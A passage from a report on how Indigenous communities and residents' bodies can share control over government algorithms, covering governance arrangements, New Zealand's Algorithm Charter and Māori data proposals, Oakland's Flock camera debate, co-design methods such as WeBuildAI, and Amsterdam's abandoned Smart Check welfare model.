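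The Commission kept its power to order income management, though a new card replaced the old one. In 2026, the state government advertised for a deputy commissioner to serve until June 2029 (Department of Women, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Partnerships and Multiculturalism, *Deputy Commissioner, Family Responsibilities Commission*, 2026). This suggests that the state expects the Commission to continue for some time.

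The Commission depends on governments for its funding and appointments, and both have at times been unreliable. Until a three-year funding deal in August 2023, it often had money for only 12 months at a time, and the federal share could arrive three to six months late. It underspent each year so that it could pay its staff and leases if governments closed it. In one year, the state didn't renew the commissioners' appointments before they expired on 30 June. Williams and every local commissioner had to stand down, and nobody could decide a case until they were reappointed shortly afterwards.

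## Shared control over whether and how a system is used

The community panels in Ceduna and the East Kimberley had no say in whether the Cashless Debit Card continued. A community needs more than one yes-or-no vote to have that say, because an agency makes a series of decisions about a system, from choosing its purpose to deciding when to switch it off. A community may have power over only some of these decisions.

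This section focuses mainly on New Zealand because Māori organisations there have made detailed proposals for sharing control of all kinds of government algorithms. In Oakland, California, the city council has had to decide whether to follow a residents' commission's advice on cameras that use image recognition to read number plates. No Indigenous body in either place appears to have binding power to stop a government's machine-learning system.

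### Four ways to share control

Suppose a city housing department wants to buy a model that estimates which tenants will fall behind on rent, and some of the tenants belong to a First Nation. The city could give the Nation a say in four ways:

- With an advisory group, the Nation's representatives give an opinion, which the department may ignore.
- With a veto, the department may go ahead unless the Nation objects by a deadline.
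- With a consent requirement, the department can't go ahead until the Nation agrees.
- On a joint board, members from both sides decide together.

A veto and a consent requirement differ mainly when a community doesn't respond. If a department writes to an Indigenous Nation about a proposed system and gets no answer for two months, the Nation may lose its veto, but under a consent requirement the department still has to wait for the Nation to agree.

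Each side's power on a joint board depends on the voting rule. If the Nation and the department each have four members and decisions need a simple majority, either side can block a proposal by voting together against it. If the department's chair also has a casting vote to break ties, the Nation's members can't block anything that the department's members agree on.

### From purpose to withdrawal

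The table applies these arrangements to seven stages. The joint board in it has equal numbers from each side and no casting vote.

| Stage | Advisory group | Veto | Consent requirement | Joint board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Can question the goal but not change it | Can reject a goal but not set another | Can hold out for a better goal but not make the agency pursue it | Can write the goal if both sides agree |
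| Data access | Can warn against using a dataset | Can block a use that the agency discloses | Can keep data out until the terms are acceptable | Can set terms and check compliance, but only for data the agency controls |
| Procurement | Can suggest contract terms | Can reject a contract, if it sees one before signature | Can insist on audit and exit clauses | Can help to choose a vendor but not redesign its product |
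| Approval | Can recommend refusal | Can refuse within the deadline | Can refuse, or simply not agree | Either side can block |
| Change | Can comment on changes it hears about | Can block a change that the agency reports | Can hold the agency to the approved version | Can approve major updates but would struggle with weekly ones |
| Suspension | Can ask for a pause | No effect on a system already running | No effect unless continued use needs consent | Can't pause the system if the vote is tied |
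| Withdrawal | Can recommend ending the system | Can block renewal, if approval expires | Can withhold renewal, if approval expires | Can't end the system if the vote is tied |

A system's purpose is the easiest thing to change and often the most important. A housing department could use the same rent records to choose whom to evict or whom to offer a payment plan, and wrongly flagging a tenant does far more harm in the first case. Somebody has usually made that choice before a vendor demonstrates its software.

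Control over data is also most useful before a model is trained. If the Nation withdraws its records afterward, the department can delete them, but the model keeps the patterns it learned from them until someone retrains it.

A vendor contract can undo a community's other powers. If the vendor refuses inspection, a joint board has to vote on a system it can't examine, and if leaving early costs three years' fees, few members will vote to leave. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis about AI systems that evaluate streets and public spaces, proposes contract terms to prevent this. The city and independent auditors could inspect the model's documentation and logs. The contract would also fix the price of updates and retraining in advance and state when the city may pause the system or return to an earlier version.

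Approval of one version of a system shouldn't automatically extend to the next. For example, lowering the score that triggers a warning from 70% to 50% could double the number of tenants flagged, even if the model stays the same. An agreement therefore has to list the changes that need fresh approval, such as a new purpose, group of people, data source or threshold. It should also allow security fixes to go ahead without waiting for a monthly board meeting.

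Giving the community and the department equal seats protects the community strongly before a system starts but only weakly afterwards, because a tied vote blocks both approval and suspension. One remedy is to let approval expire after, say, two years, so that the department needs a new majority to continue. Another is to let either side suspend the system for 30 days without the other's agreement while somebody investigates.

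Suspending a system can also carry risks. Pausing software that pays rent subsidies could leave people without money, although pausing a model that flags tenants for eviction may harm nobody. The agreement needs to specify how staff will decide cases by hand during a suspension, and the department needs to keep enough trained staff to do it.

### When the two sides cannot agree

If the board splits over a factual question, such as whether the model wrongly flags the Nation's members more often than other tenants, an expert chosen by both sides can examine the records and give a binding answer. But an expert can't determine whether the Nation should accept being scored at all. Letting an arbitrator decide this would remove the consent requirement, because the arbitrator could then consent on the Nation's behalf.

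Governments often refer a deadlock to a minister or city council, which gives one of the parties the final decision. A meeting between the minister and the Nation's leaders is fairer, but they may disagree too, so the process needs a default outcome. The default can favour the community, as the one-year limit in Canada's child-welfare law does.

Many deadlocks would matter less if the community could keep its own members out of a system without stopping it for everyone. The department could use the model for other tenants and assess the Nation's members by hand. This would answer the complaint that a few hundred people are deciding for a whole city. It works less well when members and other tenants are competing for a limited supply. If there are 50 payment plans to allocate, the two sides still have to agree on how many to set aside for the Nation's members.

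### New Zealand's voluntary charter

New Zealand's government published the Algorithm Charter in July 2020, and more than 20 agencies signed it. The Charter covers both fixed rules and machine learning, and applies most strongly to algorithms likely to cause serious harm. Signatories promise to manage bias, consult the people affected, include a Māori perspective in developing and using algorithms, and explain how algorithms inform their decisions.

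The Charter commits agencies to including a Māori perspective, which gives Māori much less than authority would. The agency still decides how risky its algorithm is, whom to consult and what to do with the answers, and the Charter gives no Māori body the power to refuse or suspend an algorithm. Te Mana Raraunga, a network of more than 100 Māori researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs, had asked for more while the Charter was a draft. Its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* (2020) supports Māori governance over Māori data.

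The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the Charter's first year and supported the general approach, but found public reporting on algorithms fragmented and incomplete. It suggested providing more detailed guidance on working with Māori, setting up an algorithm register that agencies would update every year, and considering whether to create an oversight body.

The government has acted on some of this. In December 2023 it published a toolkit for assessing an algorithm's impact, although by late 2025 no agency appeared to have published a completed assessment. It has also promised a central AI register by 2027. There is no sign of an oversight body, and the expert panel that advises the government's chief digital officer on AI has no oversight powers.

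### Māori proposals for data and AI

Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a group of iwi leaders concerned with data, published a proposal for much stronger arrangements, *Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023). The Model grew out of a formal agreement between those leaders and Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. It defines Māori data as any digital or digitisable information that is about, from or connected to Māori, so the records behind almost any national benefit-scoring system would include Māori data.

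Kukutai and colleagues want Māori to have authority over the data that agencies hold about them. They also want public money to help build a separate data system outside government, so that iwi and hapū (subtribes) can govern their own data. Workshops with Māori participants and officials produced one option for giving Māori authority over agency data, a Chief Māori Data Steward with the same standing and resources as the existing Government Chief Data Steward. Māori would set the new steward's work plan.

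Equal standing for the two stewards would be a gain, but they could still disagree. If one approves a welfare model's use of Māori data and the other refuses, a rule set in advance has to determine whether the model can run. Workshop participants expected that the wider scheme would probably need legislation, which could include this rule.

For now, the Model is guidance for agencies. Some have begun similar work. MFAT's *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024) includes a governance group, but MFAT is the foreign ministry and rarely decides benefit claims. data.govt.nz's *Māori data and AI guidance for business* describes Māori data sovereignty as a right to collect and own Māori data and to choose who uses it, but guidance alone doesn't make that right legally enforceable.

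In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga released a further framework for AI, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025). The framework called for an overhaul of the Algorithm Charter, a single AI policy across government, regular checks for bias, an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms agencies use. It also proposed the ability to exit or change a system if prejudice and stereotyping emerge. Kirikowhai Mikaere, who leads the organisation's technical work, said people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI.

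The exit proposal could give Māori the most power, but this depends on who may use it. A Māori body that can make the agency leave has the power to end a system, whereas a right that only the agency can use is little more than an ordinary contract right. The Māori body would also need the other proposals, because prejudice is rarely obvious from a single case. It could learn from the register that a system exists, and from monitoring whom the system harms.

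| Measure | Status | Binding power for Māori over a system |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Charter | Agencies have signed since 2020 | None |
| Impact-assessment toolkit | Available since 2023 | None |
| Māori Data Governance Model | Published as guidance in 2023 | None unless an agency grants it |
| Central AI register | The government has promised it by 2027 | None, though it would show which systems exist |
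| Chief Māori Data Steward | Proposed | Depends on who wins a disagreement between stewards |
| Independent monitoring body | Proposed | Depends on whether agencies must act on its findings |
| Exit from or change to a biased system | Proposed | Could be strong if a Māori body can require it |

### The Human Rights Commission and the government

In 2026, the Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* concluded that Māori must, at a minimum, have "meaningful influence" over how systems are governed and used. It also calls for any national approach to recognise Māori data sovereignty as foundational. Influence is a low minimum because an advisory group has it whenever an agency takes its advice, but the group can't stop a system if the agency rejects that advice.

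Sophie Bradwell-Pollack, a senior adviser at the commission, said there was no single solution. Businesses import much of the technology, so New Zealand can't necessarily control how developers build it, but can still decide how to use and govern it. If she is right, Māori authority over procurement and approval matters more in practice than a place on a design team.

The government hasn't accepted or rejected the commission's recommendations. Paul Goldsmith, the minister in charge of digitising government, will consider them "in due course", according to a spokesperson quoted in the Otago Daily Times. The government will table its response in parliament. It wants public agencies to use more AI, partly to raise productivity. There is a general election on 7 November 2026, so a different government may have to give the response.

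### Oakland and Seattle

Oakland, like Cambridge, requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Before the council votes, a Privacy Advisory Commission reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation. The commission has one seat for each of the seven council districts, one at-large seat and one for the mayor's representative, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can seek the council's approval without one.

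In 2025, Oakland's police asked for a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras photograph passing vehicles and record their number plates. The contract included up to 40 more cameras. The state highway patrol already managed about 300 Flock cameras in the city, according to KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate*.

The commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October. Its concerns included the risk that other agencies would get the data, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). Two members, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards and blamed a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in the commission and the council, Local News Matters reported. Hofer, a former chair, then sued Oakland, alleging that the police had broken the city's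 rules, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

The proposal didn't pass the council's Public Safety Committee, which split 2–2 on 18 November, according to Piedmont Exedra. The full council still approved the contract in December (Hoodline, 2025).

The commission's advice therefore delayed the contract by about two months at most. Public pressure might have produced the committee's tie, and so the delay, without the commission, because some 200 people had signed up to speak at the meeting. The council, which unlike the commission answers to voters, also had reasons to disagree. Police said the cameras helped them make arrests and reported 42% less vehicle theft in 2025, although a citywide fall doesn't show how much the cameras contributed.

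Significant changes to an approved system also need the council's approval. In July 2026, the police asked to widen the reasons for which officers may search the camera data, which gave opponents who had lost the argument over the contract another chance to limit the system's use. One resident who objected put the number of plates scanned in 2025 at more than 638 million, in a public comment included in the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology*.

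The commission sometimes has a smaller influence on the terms. According to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026), the police agreed in April 2026 to state in a report on another tool that they had found no violations of the city's surveillance policy. This puts the claim on record, so a journalist or a court can later test it.

Seattle divides the work in much the same way. A department writes an impact report, a Community Surveillance Working Group adds an assessment of privacy and civil liberties, and the city council decides. If the group takes longer than eight weeks, the council can proceed without its assessment. In October 2024, the council approved police cameras and software for a real-time crime centre, although the group had raised civil-liberties objections.

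Both cities' laws require the police to get the council's permission, but the residents' bodies can only advise. If these bodies miss a deadline, they lose their chance to advise, much as a community authority can lose a case by not replying in time.

### Systems that a tribe runs itself

A tribe has a much stronger claim to control its own systems. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that a tribe's algorithms for distributing benefits, managing enrolment or administering justice are part of its internal affairs, and so must remain under "tribal authority alone", even if outsiders find the results controversial. The argument follows from *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, in which the Supreme Court left a disputed membership rule to the tribe.

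Mei and Broyde extend the claim to non-members who use a tribe's systems. They rely on *United States v. Mazurie* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two non-Indian bar owners who had sold alcohol on a reservation after the tribe refused them a licence. This part of the argument is weaker because Congress had given tribes authority over alcohol sales, and because the Court held in *Montana v. United States* (1981) that tribes generally can't regulate non-members on land that non-members own. One exception covers people who enter agreements or other consensual dealings with the tribe. It might well include a non-member who signs up for a tribal service, but probably not one whose data the tribe bought from a broker.

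A tribe with sole legal authority over a system may not control it in practice. A tribe that rents a vendor's model needs the same rights as a city to audit the model and end the contract, and a small tribe may have less bargaining power to get them.

Mei and Broyde leave open the harder question of whether a tribe can veto a state or federal system that scores its members. They argue that tenant councils should be able to contest, and in some cases veto, software used in public housing. Federal rules recognise a resident council as the tenants' sole representative but give it an advisory role, so giving it a veto would probably require changing the law.

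### Five levels of escalation

Mushkani offers a detailed plan for what should happen when people object to a city's system. It has five levels:

1. The project team runs the system, keeps its logs and fixes problems within the approved purpose.
2. The department's AI and ethics office checks the documentation and compliance with the contract.
3. A "deliberative cell", a standing panel made up mostly of residents, reviews contested questions and recommends whether to pause, revise or end the system.
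4. A council committee authorises high-impact systems and major changes.
5. An independent office hears appeals, monitors complaints and can commission audits.

Suppose a model ranks pavements for repair, and wheelchair users complain that it puts their streets too low. The project team could replace bad photographs if those were the cause. But if the ranking itself undervalues kerb ramps, the residents' panel should hear the complaint, because it is about priorities. The panel could recommend pausing the model, but a city office named in the contract would have to order it.

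Mushkani would give the panel more power before a system exists than after a pilot begins. At the first stage, the panel could block a project that reduces contested values to a single score without justification, or that doesn't rule out unacceptable uses. Once a pilot is running, it could only recommend suspension, although the thesis elsewhere refers to the panel's "pause authority". A city that adopted the plan would have to state in writing whether the panel can pause a system itself, because harm is likely to appear only after the system starts.

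Infrequent meetings could also weaken the panel. If it meets every 13 weeks and complaints arrive at random, a complaint waits six and a half weeks on average. Mushkani allows extra sessions when complaints cluster or a high-impact project comes up, but a single serious complaint would still need a faster route, such as a short automatic pause.

If an Indigenous authority took the panel's place in this plan, it would rank below a committee of the city council, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to govern its own people. A better arrangement would give the authority equal rank with the committee and require both to approve any system that applies to the authority's members. The two could then jointly appoint the head of the independent office, so that neither controls the appeals.

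Mushkani acknowledges that the plan still needs testing through a full cycle of purchase, use, complaints and withdrawal. The thesis's evidence comes mainly from workshops and from studies in which Montréal residents judged images of streets. Mushkani also warns that a city can complete every form and audit without changing the system.

### Who sits on the body, who pays and who can remove them

A few people on a panel have to stand for many who aren't there. Mushkani recommends 12 to 18 members, most of them selected at random within demographic groups, with a few seats for organisations. Plain random selection would often miss small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the chance that a panel of 15 includes none of its members is

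0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

Reserving a seat for the group solves that problem, but other people may then treat the person who holds it as speaking for the whole group. Mushkani proposes a public "disagreement log" that records where members differ and why. In the Montréal studies, residents agreed more about some visible features of a street than about whether it was inclusive, and discussion narrowed only some of their differences. The log would preserve such differences instead of hiding them in a majority vote. The city would also have to record whose experience is missing from the panel.

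Reserving a seat for a district on Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission didn't guarantee that the district was represented. The commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) show that the seat for District 5, which includes the largely Latino neighbourhood of Fruitvale, was vacant in October 2023. It was vacant again in September 2025. In October 2025, the commission voted on cameras that many opponents feared would help federal immigration agents. The commission has nine seats, but only six members voted for or against.

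Random selection is usually the wrong way to choose representatives for Indigenous peoples, because they already have leaders. Te Kāhui Raraunga works for iwi leaders, which gives it a stronger mandate than a panel of Māori experts chosen by a minister. But some Māori in cities have weak ties to their iwi and may feel that its leaders don't speak for them. Adding urban Māori organisations to a joint board would help, but it would also dilute the authority of the iwi that signed the treaty. Māori are better placed than the agency to decide how to balance the two.

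A panel's independence depends on its funding almost as much as on how its members are appointed. Māori participants in the workshops behind the Māori Data Governance Model complained that the government had invested only in its own side of the partnership. Mushkani proposes paying panel members and covering the costs of childcare, translation and accessibility. The panel also needs a technical adviser who doesn't work for the agency or the vendor, or it will have to rely on their account of how the model behaves. Funding fixed for several years would protect the panel better than an annual grant, which the agency could cut after an unwelcome vote.

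Advisory groups are easy to abolish. New Zealand's government, for example, dissolved its Digital Council, which had studied public trust in automated decisions. Legislation offers more protection, but a later parliament can repeal it. In *Indigenous Hybrid Authorities*, Compton, Vivian and colleagues (2024) treat this as an unsolved problem for public bodies that apply Indigenous and state law together. Their examples concern government in general, not software.

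Two of these bodies developed very differently. Australia created the Torres Strait Regional Authority in 1994, after Torres Strait Islanders had campaigned for self-government, but it mainly provides services. The Cree in northern Quebec began with a regional authority that administered a 1975 land agreement. After more than 30 lawsuits and several further agreements, they gained the power in 2017 to make their own laws on certain lands. A signed agreement that a community can enforce in court seems to be a firmer basis for power than a board that a government can abolish at will, though few communities could afford that many lawsuits.

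To prevent a small group from taking over a panel, Mushkani suggests limited terms, rotation, conflict-of-interest rules, independent facilitators and public reasons for decisions. These measures suit a residents' panel better than a council of elders, who may hold authority for life and be related to many of the people affected. Elders could instead step aside when a decision mainly benefits a close relative, and the council could explain its decisions at a community assembly. Only the people who chose a member should be able to remove that member, because an agency that could dismiss members for voting no would control the vote.

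## Co-design as a way to write and test the rules

A joint board usually votes on rules that someone else drafted. Co-design involves affected people earlier, so that they help write the rules as well as comment on them. Agencies use the term loosely, and may describe an afternoon workshop as co-design in an annual report even if nobody changed the software afterwards.

### Four uses of a workshop

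Suppose a housing department plans to send some rent-subsidy cases to a First Nation's housing committee. It could hold a workshop with tenants and committee members for any of four purposes:

- to collect concerns, such as a tenant's fear that the committee will hear about her case after the eviction date
- to write a rule, for example that every proposed cut of more than $50 a month goes to the committee
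- to try the rule on cases, by applying it to old files and looking for any that it would have missed
- to decide whether the department may adopt the rule.

A dozen tenants can do most of this work, but only a body with a formal power to refuse can adopt a rule on the Nation's behalf. The evidence also differs by purpose. If participants wrote a rule, its wording should have changed between the first and last drafts, whereas a discussion of concerns may produce only a report that the department can ignore.

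### Listening exercises in New Zealand and Australia

In 2020, New Zealand's Digital Council, an advisory group the government later dissolved, asked 187 people about automated decisions. The participants included young people who had been in state care, blind and vision-impaired people, migrant and refugee women, and Māori and Pacific youth. Toi Āria, a design research team at Massey University, ran the workshops, according to *Can New Zealanders trust an automated government?*, a New Public essay by two people who drafted the council's report. Small groups discussed written scenarios ranging from a film recommendation to a risk score for a parole decision.

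Most participants accepted automation for some decisions, particularly simple ones with little at stake. But many, especially Māori, Pacific and blind participants, had very little trust in government departments that used algorithms for serious decisions. One person pointed out that data on reoffending cover only people who get caught and convicted, so a parole score would repeat any bias in policing.

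Participants wanted the people most affected to lead the design and oversight of algorithms, and they wanted human decisions to take priority. These wishes leave open who may override a decision, in which cases and by when. Asking people how comfortable they feel is easier than asking them these questions, but it doesn't produce a rule. The organisers could have asked them about an existing algorithm at New Zealand's accident insurer, which could settle straightforward claims in seconds and passed the others to staff. A workshop on that system might have discussed which claims should go to a Māori body instead.

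The council also commissioned a separate Māori study, *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making* (West, Wilson and colleagues, 2020). It combined a literature review with a *wānanga*, a meeting for deliberation, held at a marae in October 2020. The participants were Māori researchers, practitioners and community members with expertise in technology, but they could not speak on behalf of any iwi.

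Māori participants objected to the question about trust. The Māori language has no single word for trust, and one participant argued that if trust means a willingness to be vulnerable, nobody should expect Māori to trust government automation. Another found it hard to trust automated decisions when the manual ones had never been trustworthy. The essay acknowledges that the project's focus on trust suited Māori participants badly. The council had already chosen the question, which limited what even a well-run meeting could achieve.

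The experts also complained that Māori usually get to respond only after a system is in use. Their example was RoC\*RoI, software that estimates an offender's risk of reconviction and imprisonment from the histories of more than 130,000 people. Tom Hemopo had to take his objections to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the Treaty. West and colleagues' recommendations included testing whether algorithms treat groups equitably, having Māori take part when agencies assess their own algorithms, and running projects in partnership. One participant said people had offered many of these ideas years before.

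The Digital Council gave its report to the minister in late 2020. Neither account of the project describes a change to any particular system.

The Australian study Relational Futures asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about AI through surveys and yarning circles, a form of Indigenous group discussion. *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) reports that participants had limited trust in AI and that many were clearly willing to refuse it. Participants worried that automation would make welfare and health decisions harder to see and question. Australians had a recent example in Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that used averaged income data to claim debts from welfare recipients.

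The researchers also showed participants an invented "AI Elder" that might advise on culture. Participants asked whom it would speak for and whom it would answer to. Unlike software, an elder has obligations to other people and can lose their respect. Their questions are relevant to any agency considering replacing a panel with a model trained on the panel's past decisions.

Not everyone wanted to keep AI away; one participant feared that Indigenous people would be left behind unless they helped design these systems. Carlson and Worrell's summary doesn't report how many people took part or how many held each view, so it is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is.

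### Child-welfare workshops in the United States

Two American projects asked people different questions about machine-learning tools that predict risk to children. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. They found that distrust of the existing system explained much of people's discomfort with algorithms, and they suggested greater transparency and better communication.

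Two of the paper's authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had led the development of Allegheny County's screening tool. Their involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, and developers should listen to families. But research on how to make people more comfortable with a tool starts from the assumption that the tool will be used. A clearer leaflet about the score would do little for a mother who thinks the county shouldn't score her at all.

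Stapleton (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, began by asking whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. Seven design workshops brought together 35 people who had been affected by the child-welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that current models perpetuate existing problems or make them worse. They proposed using data to support families instead, as well as alternatives with little or no technology. For example, a county might pay a family's overdue electricity bill instead of estimating the danger to the children of living in an unheated flat.

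Both projects collected concerns, and Stapleton's participants also worked on alternatives, but neither project set out to write a routing rule. Some participants wanted no predictive tool, and their objection is a problem for anyone writing such a rule, because a rule that sends flagged families to a tribal court still needs somebody to flag them. A workshop that discusses only where the flags should go excludes these participants' position from the start. Stapleton even suggests that researchers might help communities get around child-welfare agencies or oppose them.

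### How WeBuildAI turned choices into votes

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went further and had participants build the rule. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations that distribute it. Somebody has to choose which organisation receives each donation, and a nearby one saves the driver time, while a distant one may serve poorer people. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part.

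The method had four steps:

1. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients for the same donation, described by facts such as distance, local poverty and time since the last delivery, and picked one from each pair.
2. Software used these choices to build a model of that person's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then choose whichever version represented them better.
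3. For a new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by a Borda count, in which a higher place earns more points.
4. The charity's dispatcher saw the recipients with the most points and made the final choice.

With three recipients, a first place might earn two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose three participants' models rank the recipients in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

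| Recipient | Points from three models | Points from two models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins under a Borda count, although three of the five voters put A first. A would have won a simple majority vote. A Borda count favours options that nobody ranks very low, which seems reasonable for sharing out bread. Choosing the voting method is therefore a decision about power, and so is setting the weight of each group's votes. Participants in *WeBuildAI* helped set those weights and gave the charity's staff the most.

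Lee and colleagues then tested the participants' rule by running the algorithm on the charity's past donations. Compared with the staff's decisions, it would have sent more food to places with higher poverty and poorer access to food, without making the drives much longer. The charity could still decide whether to use the algorithm.

The method would suit a community authority that wanted to rank its own waiting list. Members of a housing committee, for example, could compare pairs of cases to build a shared ranking of urgency. The method would be a poor way to settle jurisdiction, because a Nation with one vote in ten could lose the right to decide its members' cases. A model that votes for an absent person also raises the question Australians asked about the AI Elder. If members change their minds after a hard winter, their models will keep voting the old way until somebody updates them.

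### Amsterdam's welfare recipients and Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were making these selections, and more than half of the investigations that followed found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and payments may be late during an investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the serious errors and save €2.4 million a year.

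In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. The council remained unconvinced after two more meetings. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told reporters that everyone on the council was against the plan.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and it objected to using citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the method was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could answer that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt later.

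The developers removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, according to the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam. Then they carried on.

### Four measures of one model

Two months after the council's letter, the city tested the model on 11 months of recent applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, city investigators rechecked the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly selected as those with a Western one.

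Whether a model is fair depends on what one counts. The table uses the figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
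| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

On the third measure, the bias was against Dutch applicants instead, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model generally can't equalise all these measures at once. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

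That choice was defensible, and it is also the kind of rule that co-design could have settled. A welfare recipient can have a view on whether a pointless home visit is worse than a missed error without knowing how the model works. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, made a similar point when she called the meaning of bias a political and ethical question that nobody can put into a checkbox.

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted past cases in the training data by applicants' nationality. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were then about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

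### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The biases returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one.

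The city gave a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to outperform the old method with fewer false alarms and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it published the underlying counts, although it had to rely on the city to produce them. The two methods could not be compared directly in any case, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

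Project staff wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended stopping it. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm. City councillors agreed with his decision in April 2024.

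Stopping the model did not make the process fair, because applications went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet was not surprised and said her council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte, and some councillors wondered whether the city could have spent the money on more staff to talk to people.

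### What the Participation Council could do

Under the city's by-law, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the Participation Council could advise on the preparation, execution and evaluation of welfare policy, whether or not the city had asked. It could not advise on individual cases. The city's executive had to consider the council's advice explicitly but did not have to follow it, and the council had no power to stop anything.

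When the city asked for advice, the council had four weeks to give it and could extend the deadline once by up to four more. The city was to disregard late advice. If the first presentation in autumn 2021 counted as a request, the letter of March 2022 probably missed the deadline. The deadline didn't apply to unrequested advice, though, and the developers acted on some of the council's objections anyway.

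The council's clearest influence was therefore over which variables the model used. Its advice to stop did not prevent the pilot, which went ahead about a year later. The alderman's reason for eventually stopping resembled one of the council's objections, but the decision followed a failed pilot and de Zwart's recommendation, and no document shows how much the council's letter influenced it.

Elected councillors had little more influence until late in the process. IJmker learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it, and felt the city was informing councillors instead of asking them. Councillors could at least take the matter to the alderman, who answers to them.

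In December 2023, soon after the project ended, the executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and councillors repealed its by-law on 24 January 2024. According to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), this was because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. That explanation doesn't mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the council's opposition led to its abolition.

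### Replaying old cases

None of these projects asked a community body to decide old cases so that the results could improve a routing rule.

| Project | Who took part | What they did | Change to a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand workshops | 187 members of the public | Raised concerns | None reported |
| Māori expert study | Māori with expertise in technology | Raised concerns and recommended ways to govern algorithms | None reported |
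| Relational Futures | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | Raised concerns and reacted to an invented "AI Elder" | None reported |
| Brown and colleagues | 83 families, agency employees and service providers | Raised concerns | None reported |
| Stapleton | 35 people affected by child welfare or working in it | Raised concerns and proposed alternatives | None reported |
| *WeBuildAI* | A food charity's donors, volunteers, recipients and staff | Wrote a rule, which researchers tried on past donations | A new matching algorithm |
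| Smart Check | Amsterdam's Participation Council | Raised concerns and advised against adoption | The city removed some variables |

Amsterdam's test before the pilot came fairly close, because it used real applications and protected the people in them. But city investigators did the checking, and they were testing the model's accuracy. A test of a routing rule would have the authority itself decide. For the housing committee, it might work like this:

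1. The department and the Nation draft a rule and agree which results would make them change it.
2. They choose closed cases, including some that the rule would not have sent to the committee.
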